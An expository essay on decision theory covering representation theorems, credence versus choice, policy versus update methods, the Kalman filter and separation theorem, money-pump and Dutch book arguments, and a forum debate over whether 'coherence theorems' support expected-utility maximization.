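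Both sides say Ann should maximize expected utility using her own probabilities, but they disagree about how far rationality restricts those probabilities. She cannot choose using the VNM rule alone, because she has not been told the probability that Ben will choose heads. If she learns that he will toss a fair coin and place it as it lands, she knows the chance of heads is 0.5, and by the Principal Principle her credence in heads should be 0.5 too.

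## Whether probabilities must be formed before the choice

In the coin game, Ann forms a credence about Ben's choice and then works out what to do, which is the order that the second participant in the online discussion associated with the word "Bayesian". But not everyone who takes the rain ticket over the wheel ticket has to proceed in this order. Consider three people who take it:

- Clara writes down 0.7 for rain, works out both averages and picks the larger.
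- Dev calculates nothing, but he is more confident of rain than of a win on the wheel, and he takes the rain ticket for that reason.
- Erin takes a rain ticket whenever her knee aches. She has no opinion about the weather.

If Erin has suitable habits for other bets too, her choices may fit a credence of 0.7 in rain just as well as Clara's do. "Bayesian agent" could therefore mean an agent that calculates with probabilities, like Clara, one that merely has them, like Dev, or any agent that chooses as if it had them, which would include Erin.

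### What the representation theorems establish

Savage's theorem covers all three people, provided their preferences satisfy his axioms, because it assumes nothing about what produced those preferences. Pawitan and Lee therefore conclude that a person who satisfies the axioms behaves as if maximizing expected utility, and need not be aware of having a probability or a utility. They add that it is much easier in practice to start with probabilities and utilities and work out the best option from them. Bayesian statisticians usually do this, starting with a probability distribution and a penalty for errors.

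Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that philosophers have often read more into representation theorems than they contain. Describing an agent as having certain credences and utilities doesn't mean the agent has them, just as describing a bank machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one. Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Since the theorem uses only his preferences, it still assigns him his old credences and utilities.

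One might object that no mind could be like this, because beliefs and desires are partly defined by what they lead people to do. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds an assumption about how belief, desire and choice are connected, which the theorem does not supply.

The best argument for adding it is that Savage's axioms require so much. Erin's habits must cover every bet on the weather, with every possible prize. If she is also to keep choosing like a Bayesian as she sees new forecasts, her habits must change just as a credence would. It is hard to see how an aching knee could produce such habits. If someone did have them, the simplest explanation might be an internal state that tracks how likely rain is, and we could reasonably call that state a credence even if the person had never thought about it. This infers a likely cause from a pattern of choices, so it could be wrong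 in a particular case, as it is for Holmes.

The inference is weaker for real people, because their choices don't fit the pattern well. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. In the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic also found systematic preference reversals, which suggest that people often violate transitivity. Meacham and Weisberg reject the defence that the theorem describes people approximately. They argue that rival theories of choice predict behaviour better, and that the rough truths that remain, such as that people stake more on what they are surer of, were already familiar.

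Another option is to define an agent's credences as whatever probabilities the theorem assigns. Erin then has a credence of 0.7 by definition. But people who violate the axioms have no credences on this definition, so the advice to maximize expected utility would not apply to them. Those who satisfy the axioms would not need the advice, because they maximize expected utility automatically.

### From the axioms to advice

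The gap between having probabilities and choosing as if one had them also affects arguments about how people ought to choose. Meacham and Weisberg show that someone can satisfy the axioms without maximizing his own expected utility. Suppose that drinking a glass of old whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, given his actual credences and utilities, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. Jones still satisfies every axiom if his preferences match those of some puritan who maximizes expected utility. A common argument that we ought to maximize expected utility is therefore invalid. It assumes that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms and that any preferences that do so fit some credences and utilities, but those need not be the agent's own.

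The argument becomes valid if one adds that the credences and utilities in the representation are the agent's real ones. Meacham and Weisberg call this premise *Representation Accuracy* and think nobody has good evidence for it, since we have never studied people who satisfy the axioms. A more cautious conclusion is that people ought to choose as if they maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think the theorem adds nothing to an argument for this conclusion, because the conclusion only restates the requirement to satisfy the axioms.

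This seems too severe. The theorem's main achievement is to prove that someone whose preferences satisfy six conditions will rank acts by an average, which is far from obvious. The result is also useful to Pawitan and Lee's statistician, who can calculate with one distribution and one penalty and know that the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms. But if Erin's habits already produce the same choices as a calculation would, the theorem gives her no reason to replace them with one.

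### Beliefs on a different scale

Even an agent with definite degrees of belief may not have probabilities. Savage's theorem implies that only one assignment of probabilities fits an agent's preferences, but numbers that are not probabilities can fit them too. Meacham and Weisberg give an example in which each credence p below 1 becomes

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2.

A credence of 0.7 becomes 1.33, 0.6 becomes 0.5 and 0.3 becomes −0.57. Rain still gets a higher number than a win on the wheel, but the numbers for rain and no rain now add to 0.76, and one of them is negative. An agent with these degrees of belief could still choose exactly like a Bayesian by weighting utilities with 1 − 1/(f + 2), where f is the degree of belief. This formula turns 1.33 back into 0.7.

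This agent differs from a Bayesian if the new numbers describe different beliefs, but not if they describe the same beliefs on another scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. In a draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott says that until realists about credence settle which is the case, the meaning of the usual probabilities is unclear too.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda proposed in 2000 that only what all these representations share is real. On his view, it can be a fact that an agent considers rain more likely than a win on the wheel, but the figure of 0.7 comes from our choice of scale. Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then no longer explain choices by how much more likely someone considers one event than another. People hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would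 take longer to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is, presumably because they consider the two almost equally likely.

This objection is weaker for an agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms. Suppose the agent considers rain exactly as likely as drawing a starred card from ten cards, seven of which have stars, and considers each card equally likely to be drawn. Every representation preserves those comparisons, so we can distinguish a credence of 0.7 from one of 0.61 without treating either number as real. Most people make far fewer comparisons than the axioms require, so the objection still applies to them.

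David Christensen tried to connect belief to choice with a norm instead of a definition. His norm is that someone who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize that is won if B is true to the same prize won if A is true. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the agent with the rescaled beliefs also obeys this norm, so the norm can't be used to show that degrees of belief ought to be probabilities.

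### Whether indifference already involves a probability

Georg Henrik von Wright argued in 1962 that agents must have probabilities before they can have the preferences that Ramsey used to define those probabilities. Spehrs (2021), in *El papel de las preferencias en la caracterización de la noción subjetiva*, explains von Wright's argument with a farmer who would rather have a horse than a cow. The farmer is indifferent between a bet that gives a horse if it rains and a cow if it doesn't, and the same bet with the animals swapped, so Ramsey would assign the farmer a credence of 1/2 in rain.

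Von Wright thought that this indifference might not reveal a credence, because the farmer may have no idea how likely rain is and so see no reason to prefer either bet. Suppose the horse has utility 1 and the cow 0, and someone adds a saddle that raises the horse's utility to 1.1 if it rains. A farmer with no idea how likely rain is may still be unable to choose. Ramsey's method would then imply that 1.1p = 1 − p, so the farmer's credence in rain, p, would be about 0.48, whereas the method implied 0.5 before the saddle was added.

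Alternatively, the farmer may find the bets equally good because rain and dry weather seem equally likely. The farmer would then expect, over many such choices, to end up with about as many horses from one bet as from the other. But this expectation already amounts to a credence of 1/2. Von Wright therefore argues that Ramsey's definition of credence is circular, since it relies on an attitude that depends on credence. Spehrs argues that the same criticism applies to Savage.

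The axioms rule out the farmer who has no idea. The bet with the saddle is better than the original bet, which is as good as the swapped one, so a farmer with complete and transitive preferences must prefer it to the swapped one. Von Wright's example therefore gives a reason to doubt that real farmers have such preferences, but it does not show that the theorem is mistaken.

The charge of circularity has force against anyone who uses preferences to define credences, but less against someone who uses preferences to measure them. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, interprets Ramsey in the second way. He separates measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about rational belief, and treats the theorem as a solution to the measurement problem. A thermometer measures temperature because its mercury already responds to temperature, and nobody considers this circular.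 The farmer's indifference can likewise measure a credence because the credence causes the indifference.

Ramsey's remarks fit this reading. According to Spehrs, Ramsey worried that offering someone a bet might alter the opinion it was supposed to measure, which makes sense only if the opinion exists beforehand. He also admitted that psychologists had abandoned his assumption that desires and beliefs completely determine what people do, but he considered it close enough to the truth for his purposes.

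On the measurement reading, the agent has the credence before the preference, even though the proof derives the credence from the preference. This supports the second participant's account of people like Dev. But the method assumes that there is a credence to measure, so it can't show that Erin has one.

### Updating first or choosing a policy

Even an agent that starts from a probability can choose without calculating, when it chooses, how likely each outcome is. Suppose a mechanic has a credence of 0.2 that a machine has a fault. A test comes out positive for 90 percent of faulty machines and 20 percent of sound ones. Repairing the machine costs 10, whether or not it has a fault, and leaving a fault in place costs 40. The mechanic wants the lowest average cost.

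One method is for the mechanic to wait for the test result and then update. The probability that the machine is faulty and tests positive is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that it is sound and tests positive is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After a positive result, the mechanic's credence in a fault should be 0.18/0.34, or about 0.53. Leaving the machine alone would then cost 0.53 × 40, or about 21, on average, so the mechanic should repair it. After a negative result, the credence should be 0.02/0.66, or about 0.03, and leaving the machine alone would cost about 1.2 on average.

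Wald's theory of statistics, which he developed in the 1940s, suggests another method. He considered complete policies, which specify an action for every possible observation, and worked out the average cost of each policy in each state. With two results and two actions, the mechanic has four policies:

| Policy | Average cost if faulty | Average cost if sound | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
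| Repair only after a positive result | 13 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Never repair | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Always repair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Repair only after a negative result | 37 | 8 | 13.8 |

For example, repairing only after a positive result costs 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 on average if the machine is faulty. The mechanic then averages this with the cost if the machine is not faulty, using the original credence, which gives 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.2. This policy is the cheapest, and a mechanic who follows it does exactly what they would have done by updating first. Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer later called comparing policies the *normal form* of analysis and updating first the *extensive form*.

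The methods agree because the overall cost of a policy is a sum with one term for each test result. The term for a positive result is 0.34 × 10 = 3.4 if the mechanic repairs and 0.18 × 40 = 7.2 if not. Updating divides both numbers by 0.34, so repairing still has the lower cost. The mechanic can therefore choose without calculating the updated credence of 0.53.

The mechanic still needs the original credence of 0.2 in a fault, but it need not be precise. If that credence is p, the expected cost is 2 + 11p for repairing only after a positive result, 40p for never repairing and 10 for always repairing. Repairing only after a positive result is cheapest for any p between about 0.07 and 0.73. A mechanic who believes only that faults are neither very rare nor very common can choose that policy without settling on a number.

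Comparing policies becomes impractical as the number of tests grows. Ten such tests have 1,024 possible patterns of results, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, while someone who updates needs to consider only the pattern that occurs. But when the problem is small, a manufacturer can solve it once and print "Repair if the red light shows" on the machine. A mechanic who follows the label minimizes average cost, given the manufacturer's credence, without having any credence about the fault.

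This freedom to choose between methods depends on averaging utilities with a single probability distribution. Suppose an agent faces Ellsberg's urn and maximizes the lowest expected utility over every possible mixture of black and yellow balls. The agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $100, and if not, the agent can bet on red or on black. An agent that chooses a policy in advance compares winning on "red or yellow", which has a lowest probability of 1/3, with winning on "black or yellow", which has a lowest probability of 2/3, and plans to bet on black. But if the agent waits, learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in its set, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3. The lowest probabilities are now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red. A Bayesian who updates in the usual way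 never faces this conflict between the plan and the later choice.

### An inference part and a choosing part

The participants in the online discussion also disagreed about how an agent has to be built. The first restated the second's argument as the design claim that a Bayesian agent would have an inference part that assigns probabilities and a VNM part that chooses between the resulting lotteries. Someone with a trusted source of random numbers could then construct bets that the inference part would assign any desired probability, and so interact directly with the VNM part.

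The first participant thought that this worked only for agents with separate parts for inferring probabilities and for maximizing expected utility. The inference part of such an agent can be treated as belonging to its surroundings, and the rest as a VNM agent that receives probabilities from outside. But the theorems require only that an agent choose as if it inferred probabilities and then maximized, so it need not have separable parts. The participant gave the Kalman filter as an example.

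The general point about design is correct, and Erin illustrates it. But an observer can construct bets with known probabilities for an agent without examining its internals. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the observer can learn from its choices which events it treats as having a probability of 0.7, as with the face-down cards. The agent's preferences between the induced lotteries then satisfy the VNM axioms, even if no component of the agent handles lotteries.

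The Kalman filter is a surprising example, because engineers often use it as one of two separate parts in a design. The filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements but does not choose anything. It predicts the next value, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards that measurement.

Suppose an autopilot measures how far a boat is off course every minute, then shifts the boat sideways. If the boat is x metres off course and the autopilot shifts it by u metres, the loss for that minute is x² + 2u². Random drift has a variance of 1 each minute, and the measurement error has a variance of 2. After the autopilot has run for a while, the best filter's estimate is halfway between its prediction and the new reading, and the best action is to correct half of the estimated distance. If the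 filter predicts that the boat is 2 metres too far right and the reading is 6 metres too far right, the estimate is 4 metres, so the autopilot shifts the boat 2 metres left.

The *separation theorem* of control theory explains why this design is optimal. It applies when the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, the noise is normally distributed, and the controller knows all of these and remembers its past readings and actions. The best controller then estimates the state with a Kalman filter and acts as if the estimate were exact. Only the filter depends on the noise, and only the action rule depends on the costs. If the variance of the readings rises to 6, the filter moves its estimate only a third of the way towards each reading, but the autopilot still corrects half of the estimate.

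The theorem does not require the autopilot to contain two parts. Substituting one step into the other gives a single rule:

new shift = ¼ × (previous shift) − ¼ × (new reading).

If shifts to the left are negative, a previous shift of −2 and a reading of 6 give −0.5 − 1.5 = −2, as before. An autopilot with this rule behaves identically but never calculates where the boat is. An engineer who knows the design can recover the estimate by multiplying the shift by −2. So the first participant is right that an optimal agent may have no separate inference part, although in this case an equally good design with separate parts always exists.

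Someone who sees only the combined rule may be unable to tell which part of it comes from beliefs and which from values. Compare two autopilots. The first has poor readings, with a variance of 6, and the original cost of x² + 2u². The second has the original readings, with a variance of 2, but steering is more expensive, so its cost is x² + 6u². The first moves a third of the way towards each reading and corrects half of the estimate, while the second moves halfway and corrects a third. Both follow the same combined rule:

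new shift = ⅓ × (previous shift) − ⅙ × (new reading).

The two autopilots would steer identically in every sea, but other choices could distinguish them. A perfect sensor would reduce the first autopilot's average cost from 4 to 2 per minute but the second's only from 4 to 3, so their owners would pay different amounts for such a sensor. Savage's method can separate credences from utilities partly because it uses preferences between all acts, including many that an agent never gets to choose.

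Acting on a best estimate as if it were exact is not always optimal. If the mechanic's credence in a fault were 0.3, the best guess would be that the machine was sound, but leaving it alone would cost 0.3 × 40 = 12 on average, which is more than the repair. A weaker separation holds for a single agent that remembers everything it has observed and done. It can first work out its credence in each possible state and then choose using only those credences. Unlike the autopilot's action rule, its rule for choosing may depend on the noise, since some actions are worth taking for the information they provide.

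Even this can fail when several controllers must cooperate without sharing what they know. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen gave an example with two controllers, a linear system, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. The first controller's action affects what the second observes, so it can convey information as well as correct the system. Witsenhausen proved that the best pair of rules is not linear, whereas the separation theorem gives a linear rule for a single controller.

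In 2025, Jonathan Richens and co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, a capable artificial agent must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design, in the sense that one can recover the model from its behaviour. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities govern how actions change them. The agent must come close to the best possible success rate on every goal of up to n steps in sequence. To find the probability that an action has a certain result, one can offer the agent a choice between getting that result at most k times in 100 repetitions and getting it more than k times, and then vary k. If its choice switches when k is around 70, the probability is about 0.7. The estimates become more accurate as the agent handles longer goals, while an agent that pursues only immediate goals need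 not reveal any such model. The method resembles finding a matching chance by varying a wheel, but the numbers it recovers are close to the actual chances because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds, whereas Savage's axioms allow credences that are badly wrong. The proof does not require the model to be a separate component, and it does not apply to the autopilot, which never sees the boat's exact position.

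## Whether the same arguments support both rules

The first participant in the online discussion also thought that the two rules have different justifications. On this view, the VNM theorem takes probabilities as given and assumes independence, an axiom that an agent can violate without being exploited. The arguments for the Bayesian rule instead derive probabilities from the requirement that an agent avoid a *sure loss*, meaning that the trades it accepts together lose money whatever happens. The participant called such results coherence theorems and gave three examples: Dutch book theorems, Wald's complete class theorem and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Because losing money pushes agents to change, the participant expected them to become Bayesian maximizers but not VNM maximizers.

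### Paying to move a switch and move it back

The second participant replied that independence is also a condition for avoiding loss. The usual argument involves a switch with two settings. Someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the agent gets nothing if it shows more than 34. If it shows 34 or less, setting A pays $24,000 and setting B gives a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000. Suppose the agent prefers $24,000 for certain to the 33-in-34 chance of $27,000 but, as in Allais's choices, prefers a 0.33 chance of $27,000 to a 0.34 chance of $24,000. If the switch starts at A, the agent will pay $1 before noon to move it to B. If the die then shows 34 or less, the agent will pay another $1 to move it back to A.

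In the general case, the agent prefers A to B but prefers "B if E, otherwise C" to "A if E, otherwise C". In the example, E is a roll of 34 or less and C is getting nothing.

| | If E occurs | If E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Without trading | A | C |
| After trading | A minus 2 | C minus 1 |

The agent loses in both cases, whatever the probability of E, and would still lose if the die were loaded. The stated chances help to explain why the agent wanted the first trade, but the loss can be calculated without them.

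The first participant objected that the loss depends on the stated probabilities being correct, because someone might believe that moving the switch changes the probabilities enough to make it a good deal. That objection is correct for a different series of trades. Suppose somebody has told the agent that each of two wheels has a 0.5 chance of stopping on red, and the first trade replaces "A if wheel 1 stops on red, otherwise C" with "B if wheel 2 stops on red, otherwise C". If wheel 2 stops on red, the agent again pays to swap B for A.

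| Wheel 1 | Wheel 2 | Without trading | After trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | A | A minus 2 |
| Red | Not red | A | C minus 1 |
| Not red | Red | C | A minus 2 |
| Not red | Not red | C | C minus 1 |

The agent can now come out ahead, because it gets A instead of C in the third row. Let A be worth 100 and C be worth 0. If the stated chances are correct, trading lowers the agent's average from 50 to 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × (−1) = 48.5. But if the agent's credence in red on wheel 2 is 0.6, it values the result of trading at 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × (−1) = 58.4.

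The first participant used terms from finance to describe the difference: true arbitrage profits whatever happens, while statistical arbitrage profits only if the trader's probabilities are right. The participant illustrated the danger of statistical arbitrage with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. Exploiting the agent with the two wheels is statistical arbitrage, but exploiting the agent with the switch is true arbitrage, because both trades depend on the same roll. Someone who thinks that moving the switch affects the die believes that it replaces one event with another, as in the two-wheel example.

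The second participant partly conceded the objection, agreeing that independence protects an agent from loss only if there are objective probabilities, or if the agent knows that two probabilities are equal because a single source produces both. Even with this limit, the argument applies to the switch, because an event is always as likely as itself. It also applies to any agent in the VNM setting that reverses a preference in this way. Such an agent cares only about the probabilities of outcomes, so an exploiter can make both lotteries depend on the same event without changing the agent's preferences.

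### The same trades with unknown chances

The online article *Money pumping* gives a more general form of the independence condition. An agent violates it by preferring "A if E, otherwise C" to "B if E, otherwise D" although it likes B at least as much as A and D at least as much as C. The agent will pay a fee to exchange the second option for the first. Once it learns whether E happened, it has no objection to swapping back, so it has lost the fee. The loss doesn't depend on a probability, so an exploiter can use events whose chances nobody knows.

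These trades also support Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose an agent prefers "f if E, otherwise h" to "g if E, otherwise h", but prefers "g if E, otherwise k" to "f if E, otherwise k". If the agent would prefer f to g once E had occurred, an exploiter can first give it "f if E, otherwise k". The agent pays to replace f with g and, if E occurs, pays again to get f back. If it would prefer g to f, the exploiter first gives it "g if E, otherwise h" instead. If it would be indifferent, it will accept a payment smaller than the original fee to swap back, so it still loses.

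For example, with Ellsberg's urn, the agent that maximizes the lowest expected utility will pay to exchange a ticket on "red or yellow" for one on "black or yellow". If it then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates, it prefers red to black and pays again to swap back. Whether or not the ball is yellow, the agent ends up with the same prize as if it had never traded, but it has paid two fees if the ball is not yellow and one if it is. The argument for independence on the wheel therefore also supports the sure-thing principle for the urn.

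Other exploitation arguments do use probabilities. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) builds on Raiffa's coin toss, which decides which of an agent's two choices counts. The agent makes one choice for heads and one for tails, and each time pays a small fee for the option it prefers. Choosing the other option each time would have given it the same outcomes without the fees, but with those for heads and tails swapped. The agent may therefore do better by paying on a particular toss, and the comparison counts against it only if heads and tails are equally likely. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) adds an initial offer that makes the loss certain. The agent accepts this offer because it treats heads and tails as equally likely, but it loses even if the coin is biased.

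### Agents that look ahead or stick to plans

An agent that knows which trades are coming can avoid the loss in the switch example. It foresees that it will move the switch back to A if the die shows 34 or less, so it has no reason to pay beforehand to move it to B.

Gustafsson describes a series of trades that exploits this foresight. Suppose the switch starts at B, where the agent wants it before the roll, and the agent can move it to A for free after a roll of 34 or less. Someone offers to lock the switch at B for $1. The agent knows that it would move an unlocked switch to A, so refusing amounts to choosing "A if E, otherwise C", which it likes less than "B if E, otherwise C". It therefore pays, and ends up with B minus $1 or C minus $1, although it could have had B or C for free by never touching the switch. As Gustafsson points out, it does worse in every state as long as both options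 depend on the same event.

The agent can also avoid the loss by planning before the roll to leave the switch at B and refusing to move it afterwards. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that the agent then acts against its preference, because it prefers A to B when it refuses, and the descriptions of A and B already include everything it cares about. If making the plan changes the agent's preferences to favor B, the agent has avoided the loss only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticize.

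A defender of planning can reply that an agent that keeps to its plan never suffers a sure loss, while one that follows its preference at each step does. The prospect of loss does not settle which of them is rational without the further assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on earlier plans or options that are no longer available. In a more recent online exchange, a writer who favoured relaxing independence conceded that an agent that looks ahead can still end up with a worse plan than another it could have followed, and that sticking to plans has an advantage here. This dispute affects both rules, because the exploitation argument for the sure-thing principle makes the same assumption about earlier plans.

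### Axioms that these trades do not support

The trades with the switch exploit an agent that reverses a strict preference, but independence also rules out turning a strict preference into indifference. Gustafsson illustrates the difference with a deliberately implausible rule for outcomes that are good, neutral or "cancelling". The value of a lottery is its probability of a good outcome minus its probability of a cancelling one, or 0 if that difference is negative. A certain good outcome is worth 1 and a certain neutral one is worth 0. Mixing either of them with an equal chance of a cancelling outcome gives a lottery worth 0. The agent therefore prefers the good outcome to the neutral one but is indifferent between the two mixtures. This violates the form of independence that the VNM theorem needs, although the agent never reverses a strict preference.

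To exclude this rule, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a principle of dominance, which requires an agent to prefer the improved lottery when one outcome gets better and nothing else changes. The cancelling rule violates dominance because, under that rule, replacing a neutral outcome with a good one does not make the mixture better.

Continuity is harder to defend. Suppose someone would pay a fixed fee to avoid any probability of death, however small. An exploiter can collect that fee for removing an arbitrarily small probability. But the person still gets something for the money, so the loss is not certain, and *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this only almost a money-pump argument. Savage's continuity axiom, P6, has a similar problem. The agent with the rain and wheel tickets maximizes expected utility but violates P6. If it considers its plans as a whole, it will never choose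 a plan that is worse than another in every state, because that plan would also have lower expected utility. The agent therefore does not need to satisfy P6 to avoid a sure loss.

### Dutch books

The first participant's claim about the Bayesian rule is partly correct, because Dutch book arguments derive probabilities without assuming any. They use the game in which John names a price for a ticket and Patrick decides who buys it. Suppose John names a price of 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if X is true, and also 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if X is false. Patrick buys both for 0.8. Exactly one ticket wins, so John pays out 1 and loses 0.2 whether or not X is true. If John names 0.6 for each, Patrick sells him both for 1.2, and John again loses 0.2. To avoid a certain loss, John must therefore name prices that add up to 1.

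Similar arguments support other rules of probability. Suppose an agent's prices are 0.3 for a ticket on horse A, 0.3 for one on horse B and 0.7 for one on "A or B". Patrick sells the agent the ticket on "A or B" and buys the other two. The agent pays 0.7 and receives 0.6, and the payments on the tickets cancel out whichever horse wins, so the agent loses 0.1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a *Dutch book*.

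Conversely, if an agent's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss. When the prices are used as probabilities, each bet has an average gain of zero, and so does the whole set. A set that lost money in every state would have a negative average gain.

The argument assumes that the value of a bet does not depend on the agent's other bets. John, who has $100 and a credence of 0.5 in an event, would pay at most $43.75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, because each extra dollar is worth less to him than the last. He would pay the same for a ticket that pays $100 if the event doesn't happen. These prices add up to less than $100, but Patrick can't exploit them. Once John has bought the first ticket for $43.75, he will pay up to $56.25 for the second, because the two together guarantee him $100. He also won't sell either ticket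 on its own for less than $56.25.

Small stakes make this problem less serious, and stating the stakes in utility removes it. But that requires measuring the utilities first, and both the VNM method and Ramsey's method do this by assuming that the agent averages them.

The argument also assumes that the agent will buy and sell at the same price, which an agent that avoids ambiguity may not do. The earlier agent's formula gives X and not-X weights of 0.4 each and adds the remaining 0.2 to whichever has the worse result, so the agent will pay at most 0.4 for a ticket on X. If it sells the ticket at price s, it gets s − 1 if X is true and s if X is false, which it values at s − 0.6, so it won't sell for less than 0.6. The same prices apply to a ticket on not-X, so Patrick can neither buy both tickets for less than 1.2 nor sell them for more than 0.8. The agent therefore avoids the Dutch book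 even though it has no single credence in X.

Some Dutch books take place over time, like the trades with the switch. *Money Pump with Foresight* discusses one that exploits a person whose present credences do not fit the credences they expect to have later. The paper compares it with a series of trades that exploits cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Both can succeed against someone who looks ahead, but only if the exploiter is persistent. The paper uses this comparison to question whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. This doubt applies to arguments about both credences and preferences.

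The fundamental theorem of asset pricing applies similar reasoning to markets. If prices allow no arbitrage, then, apart from interest, each asset's price is an average of its possible payments, weighted by some set of probabilities. These probabilities need not be anyone's credences. Even if everyone's credence in a flood is 0.2, people may pay 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 after a flood, because money is worth more to them when their houses are under water. The probabilities derived from prices then combine belief with the value of money, as the farmer's matching chances did.

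### The complete class theorem

Wald's complete class theorem concerns complete policies, like the mechanic's. One policy *dominates* another if its average loss is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. Suppose there are finitely many states and policies, and the agent may choose among policies at random. Then, by the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it minimizes average loss under some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

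For example, a traveller can pack for sun, for rain or for both, with these losses:

| Policy | Loss if sunny | Loss if rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Pack for sun | 0 | 10 |
| Pack for rain | 10 | 0 |
| Pack for both | 6 | 6 |
| Toss a fair coin between sun and rain | 5 on average | 5 on average |

Packing for both is never the best policy, whatever the traveller's credence in sun. If that credence is q, packing for sun has an average loss of 10(1 − q) and packing for rain has an average loss of 10q. These losses add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or less.

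But neither of the other two simple policies dominates packing for both, because packing for both is better than packing for sun if it rains and better than packing for rain if it is sunny. Only the coin toss dominates it, and only if we count the toss as a loss of 5 in each state. A traveller who tosses the coin never loses 5. If it is sunny, they lose either 0 or 10, whereas they would lose 6 by packing for both. To prefer the toss, they must average the losses using the coin's known chances, which is the VNM rule.

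The proof shows why this assumption is necessary. We can plot each policy as a point, with its loss in sun on one axis and its loss in rain on the other. Random choices between packing for sun and packing for rain give the points on the line x + y = 10 from (0, 10) to (10, 0). Every available policy lies on or above this line. The equation gives sun and rain equal weights, and dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 1/2. In the general proof, every undominated policy has a similar line, or its counterpart in more dimensions. If the traveller could not choose at random, packing for both would have no such line, even though no policy would dominate it.

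The result also depends on how we measure the losses. Suppose the traveller dislikes large losses so much that the correct measure is the square of the figures in the table. Packing for both then gives a loss of 36 in each state, while the coin toss gives an average loss of 50. Packing for both is therefore undominated, and it is the best policy for a credence of 0.5 in sun. To know which measure is correct, we have to know how the traveller chooses between lotteries with known chances.

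The claim that the two rules have different justifications faces a serious problem. The complete class theorem derives probabilities for sun and rain by ruling out dominated policies, but it first assumes that the agent follows the VNM rule for coin tosses. Anscombe and Aumann similarly used preferences between lotteries to derive an agent's own probabilities.

The theorem also doesn't require agents to use their actual credences. If a traveller has a credence of 0.99 in sun, packing for rain has an average loss of 9.9, compared with 0.1 for packing for sun. Yet packing for rain is undominated, because it is the best policy if it rains. It minimizes average loss for someone who expects rain, and the theorem requires only that a policy minimize average loss under some credence.

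### Whether there are coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that an agent that does not choose as if maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. In 2023, a critic argued on an online forum that no theorem establishes this. The VNM theorem and Savage's theorem derive expected utility from axioms, and neither involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern credences and do not restrict an agent's other preferences. The complete class theorem does involve dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The critic accepted that money-pump arguments exist, but pointed out that they rely on further assumptions that may be false.

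One respondent objected that every theorem has assumptions, and that people usually leave some out when they summarize it in plain English. The respondent also gave a short proof that if an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can exploit it, its preferences cannot form a cycle of three. The two largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or only left out an assumption, and about whether "coherence theorem" is a reasonable name for a result that assumes completeness.

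The critic objected mainly to completeness, which both the VNM theorem and Savage's theorem require. Suppose an agent prefers the rain ticket to any wheel ticket with a chance below 0.5, prefers any wheel ticket with a chance above 0.8 to the rain ticket, and has no preference between these limits. This differs from indifference, because an agent indifferent between the rain ticket and a 0.7 chance on the wheel would prefer the rain ticket to a 0.6 chance. An agent with no preference might exchange a 0.7 chance for the rain ticket, then exchange the rain ticket for a 0.6 chance, and end up with a worse ticket than it started with.

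However, the agent does not have to make the second exchange. The critic suggested a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent would refuse the 0.6 chance because it has already given up the 0.7 chance, and would keep the rain ticket. The policy makes the agent's choice depend on the past, as sticking to a plan does, but it never requires the agent to act against a preference, since the agent does not prefer the 0.6 chance to the rain ticket. By contrast, the agent that leaves the switch at B has to refuse A, which it prefers.

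The critic added that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also depend on completeness. This is true of the form of independence that the VNM theorem needs, but *Money-Pump Arguments* does not use completeness to show that reversing a strict preference is irrational. The agent with the switch can therefore be exploited even if it has no preference between some other options.

An agent could thus rank every wheel lottery by its expected utility, have no single credence in rain, and still avoid sure losses by following the critic's policy. If agents change only because they lose money, this one would keep following the VNM rule on the wheel and never become a Bayesian about the weather, the reverse of what the first participant expected.
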